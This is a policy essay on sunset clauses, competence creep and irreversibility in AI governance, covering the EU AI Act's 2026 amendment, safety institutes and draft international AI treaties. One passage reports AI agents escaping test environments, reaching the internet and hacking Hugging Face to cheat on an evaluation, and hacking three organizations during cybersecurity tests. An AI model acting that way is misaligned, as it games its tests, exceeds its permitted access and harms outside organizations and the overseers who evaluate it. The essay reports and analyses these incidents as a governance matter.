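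So the American government let the treaty lapse partly because it thought terms from 2010 no longer fitted, which is close to what Koremenos thinks end dates are for. But the two nuclear powers haven't replaced it, as the coffee exporters did with each of their agreements, and they don't seem close to doing so. In November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, with no timetable and no talks on arms reductions, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has consistently refused three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller.

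It is still uncertain how much harm the expiry has done. A few days afterward, Russia's foreign minister said that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that both arsenals could nearly double if each side loaded its missiles and bombers to the maximum, but considers that highly unlikely. The two countries went through an earlier gap, from December 2009, when the previous treaty's inspections ended, to February 2011, when New START took effect. That time, though, negotiators were already working on the replacement.

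This is also one of the few cases in which states got a function back completely. Each government can again set the size of its arsenal without foreign inspections. People who worry about irreversibility could count that as evidence that time limits work, but many would probably have preferred to keep the treaty.

### What happens when renewal is routine

International bodies with sunset clauses are too few and too varied to show how often such clauses lead to closure. American states have tried them on a larger scale. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about 35 other states followed within a few years. These laws close a state agency on a set date unless the legislature votes to continue it. Richard Kearney, a scholar of public administration, found in a 1990 survey that about a dozen states had repealed or suspended their laws. Reviews took up a lot of legislators'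 time, and the agencies that closed were mostly minor.

Supporters usually cite Texas, which has kept its law since 1977. Most agencies there come up for review about every 12 years. A commission of ten legislators and two members of the public, with its own staff, reviews each agency before its expiry date and recommends what to do. The legislature has abolished around 40 agencies outright and merged or transferred the work of around 50 more, but it has continued the large majority of those reviewed.

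Even among the agencies that closed, more than half had their work moved to another agency, much as happened with coal and steel. The commission has had a larger effect on the agencies that survived. It reports that about four fifths of its recommendations since 2001 have become law. It also estimates savings of around $1 billion over several decades, which is small for a state that spends more than $100 billion a year. So the Texas process is better at repairing agencies than at closing them. That may be the best a sunset clause can do, and it relies on a permanent staff whose job is to ask whether an agency should exist.

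Deadlines have also gone wrong in Texas. In 2017 Dan Patrick, the lieutenant governor, held up a bill that would have continued several agencies, including the one that licenses doctors. He wanted to force a special session on other subjects, including a bill on which bathrooms transgender people could use. The governor called the session, and legislators renewed the agencies. In 2019 legislators failed to agree on a bill that would have moved the plumbing board's work to another agency. The board was about to close, which would have ended the state's licensing of plumbers, though hardly anybody in Texas wanted that. The governor kept the board open by using emergency powers that dated from a hurricane two years earlier.

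A government could easily start a similar fight over an AI testing body. If renewing the body's mandate every five years required all members to agree, one government could refuse until it got a trade concession.

### Renewing what should end and losing what should stay

Time limits can fail when members renew something that should have ended. The textile quotas before 1995 are the clearest case, because they raised prices for consumers and held back poorer exporters for decades. ENISA and the FATF might also be cases, but the evidence is weak because the problems they work on grew. Time limits can also end something that should have continued, as happened with the joint team in Syria and arguably New START, and nearly happened with the Texas plumbing board.

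Review clauses and automatic renewal can keep an arrangement going without good reason, because it continues unless someone acts to end it. The UN's new review clauses are therefore unlikely to shut much down on their own. A fixed end date can cause the loss of something useful, because the old agreement expires even if a new one may take years to negotiate. A scheduled phase-out reduces the risk of endless renewal and gives people time to adjust, but it assumes that nobody will need the arrangement later, and governments tend to leave the painful part to the last step.

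Sunset clauses can fail in two ways, depending on who has to agree to the renewal. If the people who decide all benefit from the body, as with the FATF, they will probably renew it without much thought. An opponent with a veto can end the body however useful it is.

The earlier example of an uncertain transfer of power shows how the two errors trade off. The transfer brought 10 at once and then, with equal odds, a further benefit of 20 or a loss of 30. Let r be the probability that members renew a body that has turned out well, and e the probability that they end one that has turned out badly. The transfer is then worth

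10 + ½ × 20r − ½ × 30(1 − e) = 10r + 15e − 5.

- Without a time limit, a good body always continues, so r is 1. If members have only a 20 percent chance of ending a bad one, the transfer is worth 8, which is less than the 10 they could expect from waiting.
- With a sunset clause that raises e to 0.6 and lowers r to 0.8, it is worth 12, so centralizing now is better than waiting.
- If a veto lowers r to 0.4, it is worth 8 again, and the clause has gained them nothing.

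These numbers are invented, but they show why a sunset clause can make a transfer worth accepting, and why the voting rule for renewal matters about as much as the expiry date.

Drafters can also choose which side must win a vote when a time limit runs out. In 2015 the UN Security Council lifted most of its sanctions on Iran as part of the nuclear deal. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia could not use its veto to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, less than two months before the mechanism was due to expire. The sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China dispute that this was lawful. The approaching deadline probably hurried the three governments into using a power they might otherwise have held back.

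An AI testing body could have different defaults for different powers. An emergency order to take a model offline might lapse after a few months unless a large majority of members renewed it, because a mistaken order does more harm the longer it lasts. Routine testing might continue unless a majority voted to stop it, because otherwise a single government could end the tests, and the body couldn't quickly replace the testers it lost.

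## AI bodies and AI laws since 2023

Governments have already moved some AI functions to a higher level, mostly in the EU. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It also places duties on companies that make general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. National authorities supervise most AI systems, while the Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office, which it set up inside its own administration in January 2024. Unlike ENISA in its early years, the office has no end date.

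### Where the AI Act stops

The EU AI Act has two treaty articles as its legal basis, according to the copy in Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI Act & UK AI Principles Navigator*. Article 16, on personal data, is the basis for the restrictions on facial recognition by police. Article 114, the single-market power, is the basis for nearly everything else. Since the tobacco cases, the Court of Justice has mostly accepted Article 114 as a basis for laws that also protect health or safety, so a legal challenge to the Act would probably fail. Nobody had much reason to bring one either, because all 27 governments endorsed the text in February 2024.

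The AI Act excludes national security from its scope. Article 2(3), which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, protects the member states' competences in that field "regardless of the type of entity" that does the work for them. It also exempts systems that people use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In 2020 the Court of Justice held that EU privacy law still applied when governments ordered telecoms companies to keep customers' data for national security, because companies were doing the work. The Act's drafters seem to have included the phrase about entities to avoid the same result. Because the exemption for systems requires exclusive use, a model that a defence ministry and a bank both use stays within the Act, at least for the bank.

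The Act also excludes models developed purely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, a limit that became important in 2026.

### Powers that renew themselves

The Commission can change parts of the Act without a new law. A general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train counts by default as posing "systemic risk", and its maker has to evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can raise or lower that number. It can also alter the list of high-risk uses, within the Act's conditions. The hypothetical AI testing body would face the same questions about its threshold, including who can change it, which the EU has settled by giving that power to the Commission.

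The power to change these things runs for five-year terms from August 2024 and, as is common in EU law, renews automatically. The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), restates that the Parliament or the Council can prevent renewal by objecting at least three months before a term ends. Either can also revoke the power at any time, or block a particular change within three months of receiving it, or six if it asks for longer.

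These controls are stronger than those most members of international bodies have, but all of them require a majority against the Commission. If the Commission lowered the threshold to 10²⁴ operations, opponents would need 361 of the Parliament's 720 members, or a qualified majority of governments, to block the change. If the Commission had to propose the same change as an ordinary law, a blocking minority of as few as four governments could stop it. The legislators therefore made changing the threshold much easier than adopting it was. They did so openly, so a later change would be authorized, but only in advance and by people who could not know what models would look like.

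The Act also requires the Commission to evaluate, by August 2028, whether the AI Office has sufficient powers and whether to upgrade it and increase its resources. By August 2031 the Commission has to assess enforcement and, where appropriate, propose changes, which could include creating an EU agency. Neither provision requires it to consider whether national authorities could take back any of the work. The Commission could consider this anyway, but it would be assessing its own office, since the AI Office is part of the Commission.

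### The 2026 amendment

In November 2025, when most of the AI Act did not yet apply, the European Commission proposed amending it as part of its simplification programme. The *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) lists "centralising oversight" of many AI systems with the AI Office as one of the simplifications. Later in the document, the Commission calls this a "transfer of competences".

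The transfer changed Article 75. The 2024 wording, in Springlex's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems* (2024), covered systems whose maker had also made the underlying model, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model.

| | 2024 Act | Commission proposal, 2025 | Final text, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office's role | Powers to monitor and supervise | Exclusive supervision | Exclusive supervision |
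| Systems built on the maker's own model | Covered | Covered | Covered, also when two firms in one corporate group made them |
| Systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines | No special rule | Covered | Covered |
| Exceptions | None listed | Products under other EU safety laws | Those products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and systems provided by police, border authorities or financial institutions |
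| Enforcement powers | Those of a national market authority | Commission to define them later | Mostly written into the law |

The Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The governments approved it on 29 June. The Council of the EU's *Council gives final green light to simplify and streamline rules* says the text "clarifies" the AI Office's competences by listing exceptions.

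This description is fair for systems that a company builds on its own model. The preamble to the 2024 Act already called for EU-level supervision of such systems, to avoid overlapping competences, and left all other cases to national authorities. Legislators had apparently meant the AI Office to supervise these systems alone, and the new exceptions took some of that work away from it.

The rule on platforms is an authorized expansion of the AI Office's powers rather than competence creep. Under the 2024 text, national authorities supervised a social network's AI feature if it ran on another company's model, and now the AI Office does. Makers of high-risk systems under the office's supervision also have to report serious incidents to it first, and it is now responsible for checking some of those systems before they go on sale. Legislators voted on a provision that assigned supervision and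 included the word "exclusively", so it is hard to argue that they didn't know what they were deciding.

The Commission's justification is more worrying than the change itself. On subsidiarity, it reasoned that the Act was an EU law, so amendments to it had to be made at EU level. This is true of any amendment, including one that returns powers to member states, and it doesn't address whether national authorities could do the job. The same reasoning would let the EU move enforcement of any of its laws to Brussels without considering that question. The Commission also skipped an impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. If the Court of Justice adopts the stricter approach that Ćapeta proposed, a justification like this one shouldn't pass.

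The Commission did have better reasons available. It already supervised the models, and 27 authorities examining the same chatbot would waste effort and might reach different conclusions. Many governments were also late in setting up their authorities. But national supervision had not yet been tried. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*, the AI Office's exclusive competence began on 2 August 2026. The 2024 version would have started to apply that same day, so national authorities lost the role before they had performed it.

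This affects how easily member states could take the supervision back. The Commission estimated that the new tasks needed 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could move from other work. It counted the supervision that member states would no longer have to do as an offsetting saving. Britain made a similar saving for decades by leaving its nuclear safeguards to Euratom. The law does keep some skills at the national level, because national inspectors can investigate on the AI Office's behalf and national authorities still supervise most of the organizations that use these systems.

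### What the legislators cut and what they added

The Commission had proposed to decide when the high-risk rules would start, subject to a final deadline and depending on whether technical standards were ready. Governments and the Parliament instead set fixed dates of December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission had also proposed voluntary agreements with interested governments for real-world tests of AI in products such as cars and aircraft. Under the final law, each government can adopt its own framework for these tests and only has to notify the Commission.

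Legislators also wrote the AI Office's enforcement powers into the law. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, seal rooms and order a company to give them access to its AI systems. If national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the judge may check that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but not whether it is necessary.

The preamble contains an unusually direct guard against competence creep. Where the law attaches conditions to one of the AI Office's powers, the office may not avoid them by using a related general power. This is a useful model for other founding texts, but the office may still use general powers that the law does not specify, and courts treat a preamble as a guide to interpretation rather than as a binding rule.

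The legislators also added a ban that was not in the Commission's proposal. It prohibits AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It covers systems intended for this use and systems that foreseeably produce such images because they lack reasonable safeguards. A law meant to simplify the AI Act therefore also extended it, in response to the spread of "nudification" apps, though few people would call that a power grab.

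The Commission also got new powers. By August 2027 it must specify where other EU product laws protect people equally well, so that parts of the AI Act need not apply. The recital explaining this power was in none of the three institutions' opening positions and appeared only in the agreement of May 2026, judging by a table of the negotiating texts, European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The Commission will use this power to reduce companies' duties, and national governments will gain no authority from it.

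Machinery makers got a similar arrangement. Most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to their products, but the Commission has to add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law. The amendment did take a few powers away from the Commission, such as the power to make industry codes of practice generally valid across the EU. The Commission itself had proposed giving up that power.

### An exclusive power with few people behind it

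The AI Office's main enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on the same day in August. The office can demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. The unit responsible had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The amendment requires "adequate resources" for the office but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget procedure.

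Exclusive competence makes a staff shortage more serious, though the shortage may reassure anyone who fears an overmighty regulator. A national authority that suspects a chatbot supervised by the AI Office of breaking the law can no longer act alone. It has to send a reasoned request, and the office has up to four months to reply that it will act or explain why it won't. The office has to take "utmost account" of the request, but the national authority seems to have no way to take over the case if the office declines. A common body that is too busy to act could therefore leave the same gap that Scharpf feared when a common body can't agree.

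### Agents that escaped from their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment, found a way onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the evaluation they were taking. Days later Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. According to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, both companies told the Commission before the public, and the officials might follow up more formally.

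In October the AI Office sent both companies requests for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Some lawyers objected that the Act covers only models already on the market, not models in testing. A Commission official answered that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them once a model got out and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* calls this a broad interpretation that could start the first legal fights over the Act.

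Under this theory, the research exclusion stops applying when something goes wrong. This is awkward because the exclusion depends on what a developer is doing, not on the outcome. The theory also resembles *Wickard*'s reasoning from market effects. The exception for real-world testing might help the Commission, since an agent that attacks a real company is operating outside the laboratory. But the Act defines such testing as testing a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended the attack.

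Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published on 4 December 2026, reports a different theory from people familiar with the case, who said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This theory has better support in the text, because makers of models with systemic risk have to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The preamble also states that such models should always be subject to these duties. A company that already sells a model in the EU would have trouble arguing that its duties pause whenever it tests the same model internally. The defence is stronger for a model that the company has never released.

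If the Commission relies on the duty to assess risks, it will be enforcing what legislators wrote. Relying on the effects of the escape would extend the Act by interpretation, which would be the closest the AI Office has come to competence creep. As of early December the Commission had only requested information, and Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A fined company can challenge the decision at the Court of Justice, so judges may eventually settle what the exclusion means.

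The case also shows why a higher-level body might need this power. The companies were American, while Hugging Face has large operations in France, and no single member state was clearly entitled to handle the incidents alone. But that need doesn't create a legal basis, and if the exclusion covers the tests, the EU's legislators can change it openly, as they changed Article 75.

### Summits, safety institutes and the UN

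Outside the EU, governments have mostly created meetings, research institutes and advisory panels. The AI summits show how quickly a purpose can change when no founding text fixes it. Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that focused on the most capable models and on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

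In May 2024 the Seoul summit made innovation and inclusion equal priorities with safety. In February 2025 the French government called its event the AI Action Summit and added jobs, culture, energy use and AI in the public interest to the agenda. The United States and Britain did not sign the summit's main statement. India held the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026 with seven working groups, one of them on safe and trusted AI.

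The summits' mission has drifted, but their power has not grown. They have no permanent staff or budget, and each host chooses the agenda, so there are no powers for governments to take back and no institution to overrule. Within two years, the governments most concerned about catastrophic risks had partly lost their forum. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, is a more durable product of Bletchley. It has kept to its defined brief, which is to summarize the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it carries.

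Safety institutes moved in the opposite direction. Britain and the United States both announced one in November 2023, and a year later ten members, including the EU, formed an international network of them. In February 2025 Britain renamed its own the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on crime and national security and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US government renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to work on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and to guard against foreign rules that burden American companies.

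In December 2025 the network also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes what the members do together.

National governments therefore redirected their institutes within about 18 months, without much resistance. This is evidence against the idea that AI bodies are already hard to control, but one minister can instruct these national offices. An international body with dozens of members would take longer to redirect, which would delay both good and bad changes. The British institute narrowed its work, while the American one gained the purpose of protecting companies from foreign regulators, which has little to do with testing models.

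The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. They review existing research on non-military AI and write an annual summary report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They can't inspect labs, test models or recommend rules. The Assembly also set up a Global Dialogue on AI governance, with meetings in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Governments are due to consider both the panel and the Dialogue when they review the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, in the session that begins in September 2027.

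Even the UN's scientific panel on AI, which only reviews existing research, drew an accusation of competence creep. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's members, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate. It is hard to see how a literature review that member states voted for could be an overreach. The objection makes more sense as a warning about what the panel might lead to. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI.

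American opposition probably limits what these bodies can become more than their founding texts do. The US government can refuse access to the leading American labs' models, as it did for a time with Britain's institute. This limit also fits Liu's finding that European bodies moved towards digital work after ChatGPT's release while US-led ones did not.

### Centralization inside the United States

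At home, the same American government has tried to move power over AI from the states to Washington. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill, by 215 votes to 214, that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money, then agreed with Marsha Blackburn on a version that would last five years and allow state laws on matters such as child safety. Blackburn withdrew her support, and on 1 July the Senate removed the whole provision by 99 votes to 1.

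The time limit would have returned power by default, because state laws would have become enforceable again when the suspension ended unless Congress acted. Shortening it from ten years to five was an attempt to win over doubters, as Koremenos would predict, but it failed. Opponents' stronger complaint was that Congress would suspend state rules without replacing them with federal ones. Unlike the EU's transfers, which give someone else the job of regulating, this one would have left much of that job undone. If AI had changed as much during a ten-year suspension as it has since 2015, the states would have got back laws that hardly fitted the technology.

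In December 2025 President Trump tried again with an executive order. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, directed officials to withhold some broadband money from states with laws they considered onerous, and asked for a proposed national law. The order has no expiry date, though any president can revoke it. It can't cancel a state law by itself, so the states keep their powers unless a court or Congress takes them away.

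The federal government has gone furthest in testing models before release. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an analysis published by Lawfare, a site on national security law, argued that the result was licensing in practice.

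That description seems right. A company that has watched the government force a competitor's models off the market will not treat a request for early access as optional. Congress passed export controls to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, and no legislator voted to require permission to release AI models. The framework therefore matches Garben's first form of creep, the use of a power meant for something else, better than anything the EU or the UN has done with AI so far.

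US federal testing of frontier models before release is a new function rather than a transfer from the states, none of which was doing such testing. No lower level therefore has the staff or experience to take it over. The arrangement developed in about a month, without a treaty, a new agency or a published mandate. The EU's rules are much clearer in this case, although critics who want to keep AI powers away from international bodies often assume that national governments will hold those powers under clearer rules. But the American arrangement may be easier to end, because a new president could drop it on the first day.

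### Time limits that have not come due

Three years are far too short to show whether any of this is irreversible. Even international organizations that ended typically lasted much longer. No member state has tried to take an AI function back from the EU, and the high-risk rules, which make up most of the AI Act, don't apply until December 2027. Early behaviour can also mislead. The AI Office may look restrained because it has few staff, and the network of institutes may look easy to redirect because governments have invested little in it.

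None of the main review and renewal dates has arrived yet.

| Arrangement | Date | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Session from September 2027 | The review ends nothing by itself |
| Evaluation of the AI Office | 2 August 2028 | The office keeps its powers |
| Commission's power to change the AI Act's threshold | End of July 2029 | Another five years |
| Commission's power to limit overlapping duties | July 2031 | Another five years |
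| Assessment of enforcement, including a possible EU agency | 2 August 2031 | Enforcement continues as before |

The 2029 renewal will be the most informative, because it will show whether the Parliament or the Council debates the Commission's report on its use of the power and asks for changes, or whether the period continues automatically. The report is due by about November 2028, and either institution would have to object by about the end of April 2029 to stop the renewal.

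## Limits written into proposals for an international AI body

The EU and the UN have already set the terms of their AI bodies, but the founders of a new international body could still choose theirs. Researchers have published several designs, mostly to address concerns other than competence creep and irreversibility. Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that people who propose treaties to limit AI have focused on the restrictions and paid little attention to how those restrictions would loosen or end.

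### What the designers propose

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) is a partial exception. It warns that a central AI body could be brittle, because many issues would depend on one institution and its failure would do more damage. An ineffective body that survived could also block better ones. Its example of slow adjustment is the International Labour Organization, which struggled in the 1990s to reform how it makes rules and who takes part. The paper lists remedies in a single sentence: periodic renegotiation, modular expansion, rules based on principles, and sunset clauses. It adds that such approaches have often succeeded, which slightly overstates the record of sunset clauses, since many bodies have made renewal routine.

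*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divides the work among four possible bodies: a commission to assess the science, a governance organization to set safety standards, a collaborative to spread access to AI, and a safety project to do research. The paper groups tasks that fit together and have precedents, and it doesn't claim that the split would limit any body's power. The split might do so anyway, because judges could use the boundaries between neighbouring AI bodies to limit each one, as such boundaries helped the World Court to limit the WHO. But the governance organization's role could grow, since the paper suggests that it might also monitor compliance with some future set of rules.

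Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, prefers to agree on interim terms first and settle the final terms later. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends Intelsat's interim agreements as a model for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. The main attraction is speed, since governments set up Intelsat in two years because they could postpone their hardest disagreements.

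Intelsat's interim terms guaranteed the United States more than half the votes however many countries joined. In return, the United States had to convene talks on permanent terms, which capped its share of the votes at 40 percent. The permanent terms redistributed power among the members but returned no responsibilities to them, because a permanent organization replaced the interim one. The bargain also worked because everybody expected the American lead to shrink. Forethought concedes that the United States might be less willing to make the same bargain if its dominance in AI were growing.

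Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a rough note, drafts a treaty for such a project. Members would agree on definitive terms within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Renegotiating then is risky. Forethought has argued separately that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government, so the other members might by then be unable to refuse its demands. The note's protection against this is partly physical. Leaders of every founding member could switch off the project's data centres, and if the technology allows it, nobody could decrypt the models unless two thirds of the founding members agreed.

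The draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally can't leave such a treaty unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that would be hard to leave. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears that AI much smarter than people would lead to human extinction. Their draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations and restrict research towards superintelligence. The treaty would have no end date, though members would hold a review conference every three years. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the treaty and could amend it by consensus, so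 other members could be bound by changes they never voted on.

Any member could leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests, a condition taken from arms control treaties. During that time, it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. After it left, other members could still sabotage or attack its AI facilities as a last resort if they had credible evidence that it was working on superintelligence.

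Those terms give members almost no right to leave. Scher and colleagues intend this because they think one departure could restart the race. If they are right about the danger, irreversibility is the treaty's main purpose, and a critic would have to argue with them more about AI than about institutions. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, covers similar ground but says several treaties would probably share the work. That would at least let members drop one part and keep the others.

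Finke prefers a short, five-year term for a treaty that limits the computing power used in training, while a new organization works out when members could safely relax the limit. If the members couldn't agree on its conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. They could also leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke chose four months so that members would have time to respond if an outsider was catching up, since the fastest builders have finished a large data centre in about that time.

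None of the treaties Finke surveyed, on subjects from warships to the ozone layer, states the conditions under which it has served its purpose and should end. Their drafters mostly wrote rules for members who want to leave early.

| | Scher and colleagues | Forethought's 2026 draft | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited, with a review every three years | Interim, until five years after AGI or 2045 | Five years, with a possible two more |
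| Who may change the technical limits | Technical staff, subject to an American or Chinese veto | The project itself | Members, on conditions that a new organization proposes |
| Leaving | 12 months' notice and loss of AI chips | No clause | Four months' notice |

### An authority that is better at everything

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) considers a higher level of government that is an AI system far more capable than any human institution. It would have a limited task, and people would regularly vote on whether to keep it. Rost names three ways it could still outgrow its limits and a remedy for each.

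- Legislatures see how well it does its first job and give it others. Each vote is democratic, but the lower levels gradually lose their work. Rost's remedy is a mandate that is hard to change.
- A crisis pushes it to act beyond its mandate, and people approve afterwards because the action worked. The remedy is to agree on crisis rules in advance.
- The edges of its field are vague, and it keeps finding connections to neighbouring fields. The remedy is an independent referee who decides where the edges are.

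Bodies with human staff grow in these ways too, as the WHO did over SARS and the IOM did over Ebola.

Under subsidiarity, a higher authority should take over a job only if it would do the job better than lower levels. A superhuman AI authority could pass that test for almost any job, so the test would no longer limit it. The remaining argument for local control is that communities may reasonably prefer to govern themselves even when they do it worse. Rost thinks better institutional design, such as court-enforceable limits, might solve this problem, but admits that the limits would have to hold even when the authority could show that crossing them would help.

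This argument depends on Rost's simplifying assumption that only the higher level has such a system. If national governments could run comparable systems, they would be roughly as capable as the higher authority, and subsidiarity would again limit that authority. The argument is weak for a testing body with human staff, but it would get stronger if the body relied more and more on AI testers that its members didn't have.

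### The testing body's limits, clause by clause

The founders of the hypothetical testing body would probably start with a closed list of tasks. Such lists have sometimes held, as when the World Court kept the WHO to its listed functions and the OPCW's staff declined to extend their Syrian mandate to other countries. The list should name actions, such as testing a model or publishing a result, rather than purposes, which are easier to stretch. Forethought's 2026 note, for example, proposes a project aimed at "preventing destructive or destabilising applications of AI technology", which could justify almost any action.

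A closed list of tasks fails unnoticed when staff take up new subjects under an old task. Testing a model for political persuasion, for example, still counts as testing. The founders would therefore need to list the dangers the body may address as well, and that list is likely to go out of date first. Somebody also has to enforce the limits. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, disputes go to the council that runs it, so a small member complaining of overreach might be complaining to the governments responsible. Rost's independent referee would be better, as long as any member could bring a case.

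Named exclusions would bar the body from fining companies or ordering them to withdraw a model. The EU's exclusion for pay shows that this can work, at least in part. The testing body's own members would probably be the ones to weaken these limits. As an incentive to join, Ho and colleagues suggest that states might refuse to import AI from countries that the governance organization hasn't certified, much as they refuse flights from countries without certification from the International Civil Aviation Organization. If members treated test results this way, the body would in effect have the power to block models, despite the exclusions in its treaty.

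The founders could make members promise never to attach consequences to a result, but then there would be little point in testing. A reasonable compromise is to let each government decide what a failing result means on its own territory. Companies would still be under pressure to pass, but a government could later change its decision without asking the others.

The rule for changing the threshold matters more than its starting value. Forethought's 2026 draft lets the project change its own threshold and doesn't list that change among the major decisions that need two thirds of the votes. The United States would hold 52 percent, so on a literal reading it could change everybody's threshold alone. Scher and colleagues let technical staff change the threshold unless the United States or China vetoes it. Giving each government a veto might work with two governments, but with twenty it would probably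 prevent any change. The EU's rule lets the Commission act unless a majority objects, which makes the threshold too easy to change.

For the testing body, staff could propose a change to the threshold and members could approve it by a qualified majority, with a cap on how far it may move in one term. This could still fail if staff were free to change the counting method. Scher and colleagues needed a separate limit for post-training, the further training of a finished model, because developers could otherwise keep improving existing powerful models.

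The founders could also set an expiry date. Expiry dates have worked best where opponents could block renewal, as textile exporters could. Finke adds that developers who expect a limit to lapse can prepare for that, and that lobbyists can organize around the date. Both problems seem worse for a ban on large training runs than for testing. A company can stockpile chips for the end of a ban, but it can respond to a testing requirement only by delaying a release. If a majority of members could renew the testing body, no single government could close it by blocking renewal, but routine renewal would become more likely.

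A small emergency power that expires automatically may be safer than none. Rost's account of crises suggests that a body without emergency powers might act anyway, and that its members would then approve a power that nobody had limited. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the technical body can immediately change the thresholds or the boundaries of banned research if delay would be dangerous. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

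That clause doesn't stop the same official from reissuing the same change on day 31, although either government on the council could veto it. The testing body's treaty should forbid reissuing a change when the facts haven't changed. An automatic end can also come too early, because a model that has escaped from its developer doesn't become harmless after a month, and the order would lapse if members couldn't agree to extend it.

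Exit rights can be much looser for a testing body than for a ban on superintelligence, because a state that stops submitting its models for tests threatens the others less than one that starts building superintelligence while they keep to the ban. Looser rules also make it easier to rejoin. The United States left the Paris Agreement on climate change, rejoined soon afterwards and has since withdrawn again. The main weakness of loose exit rules is that the threat of leaving gives the most leverage to states that host the leading labs.

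Members might also want to take back one task without leaving the body. The founders could allow this, but Iran's on-and-off acceptance of the IAEA's wider inspections suggests that the states most in need of inspection would be the likeliest to do it.

A state that takes testing back also needs people who can do it, as Britain found with nuclear safeguards. Of these drafts, the one by Scher and colleagues comes closest to protecting that ability. It has the United States and China each run their own verification effort, with the technical body passing them everything it learns. Scher and colleagues included this provision because the two governments don't trust each other, but it would also let both continue verification if the body closed. Other members would have no such right to the data.

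The testing body could go further by having national institutes run the tests to a common design, with access to models and data written into the treaty. Governments would be tempted to save money on these institutes because, as *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* points out, separate organizations each have to invest in the same scarce machine learning experts. Many small states would never have the staff to run the tests.

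### The objection that AI moves too fast

Someone who worries more about AI than about institutions might find most of these limits reckless, because AI changes so fast that a tight mandate may be obsolete within a year. Ho and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the "frontier" models of a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. They cited estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years.

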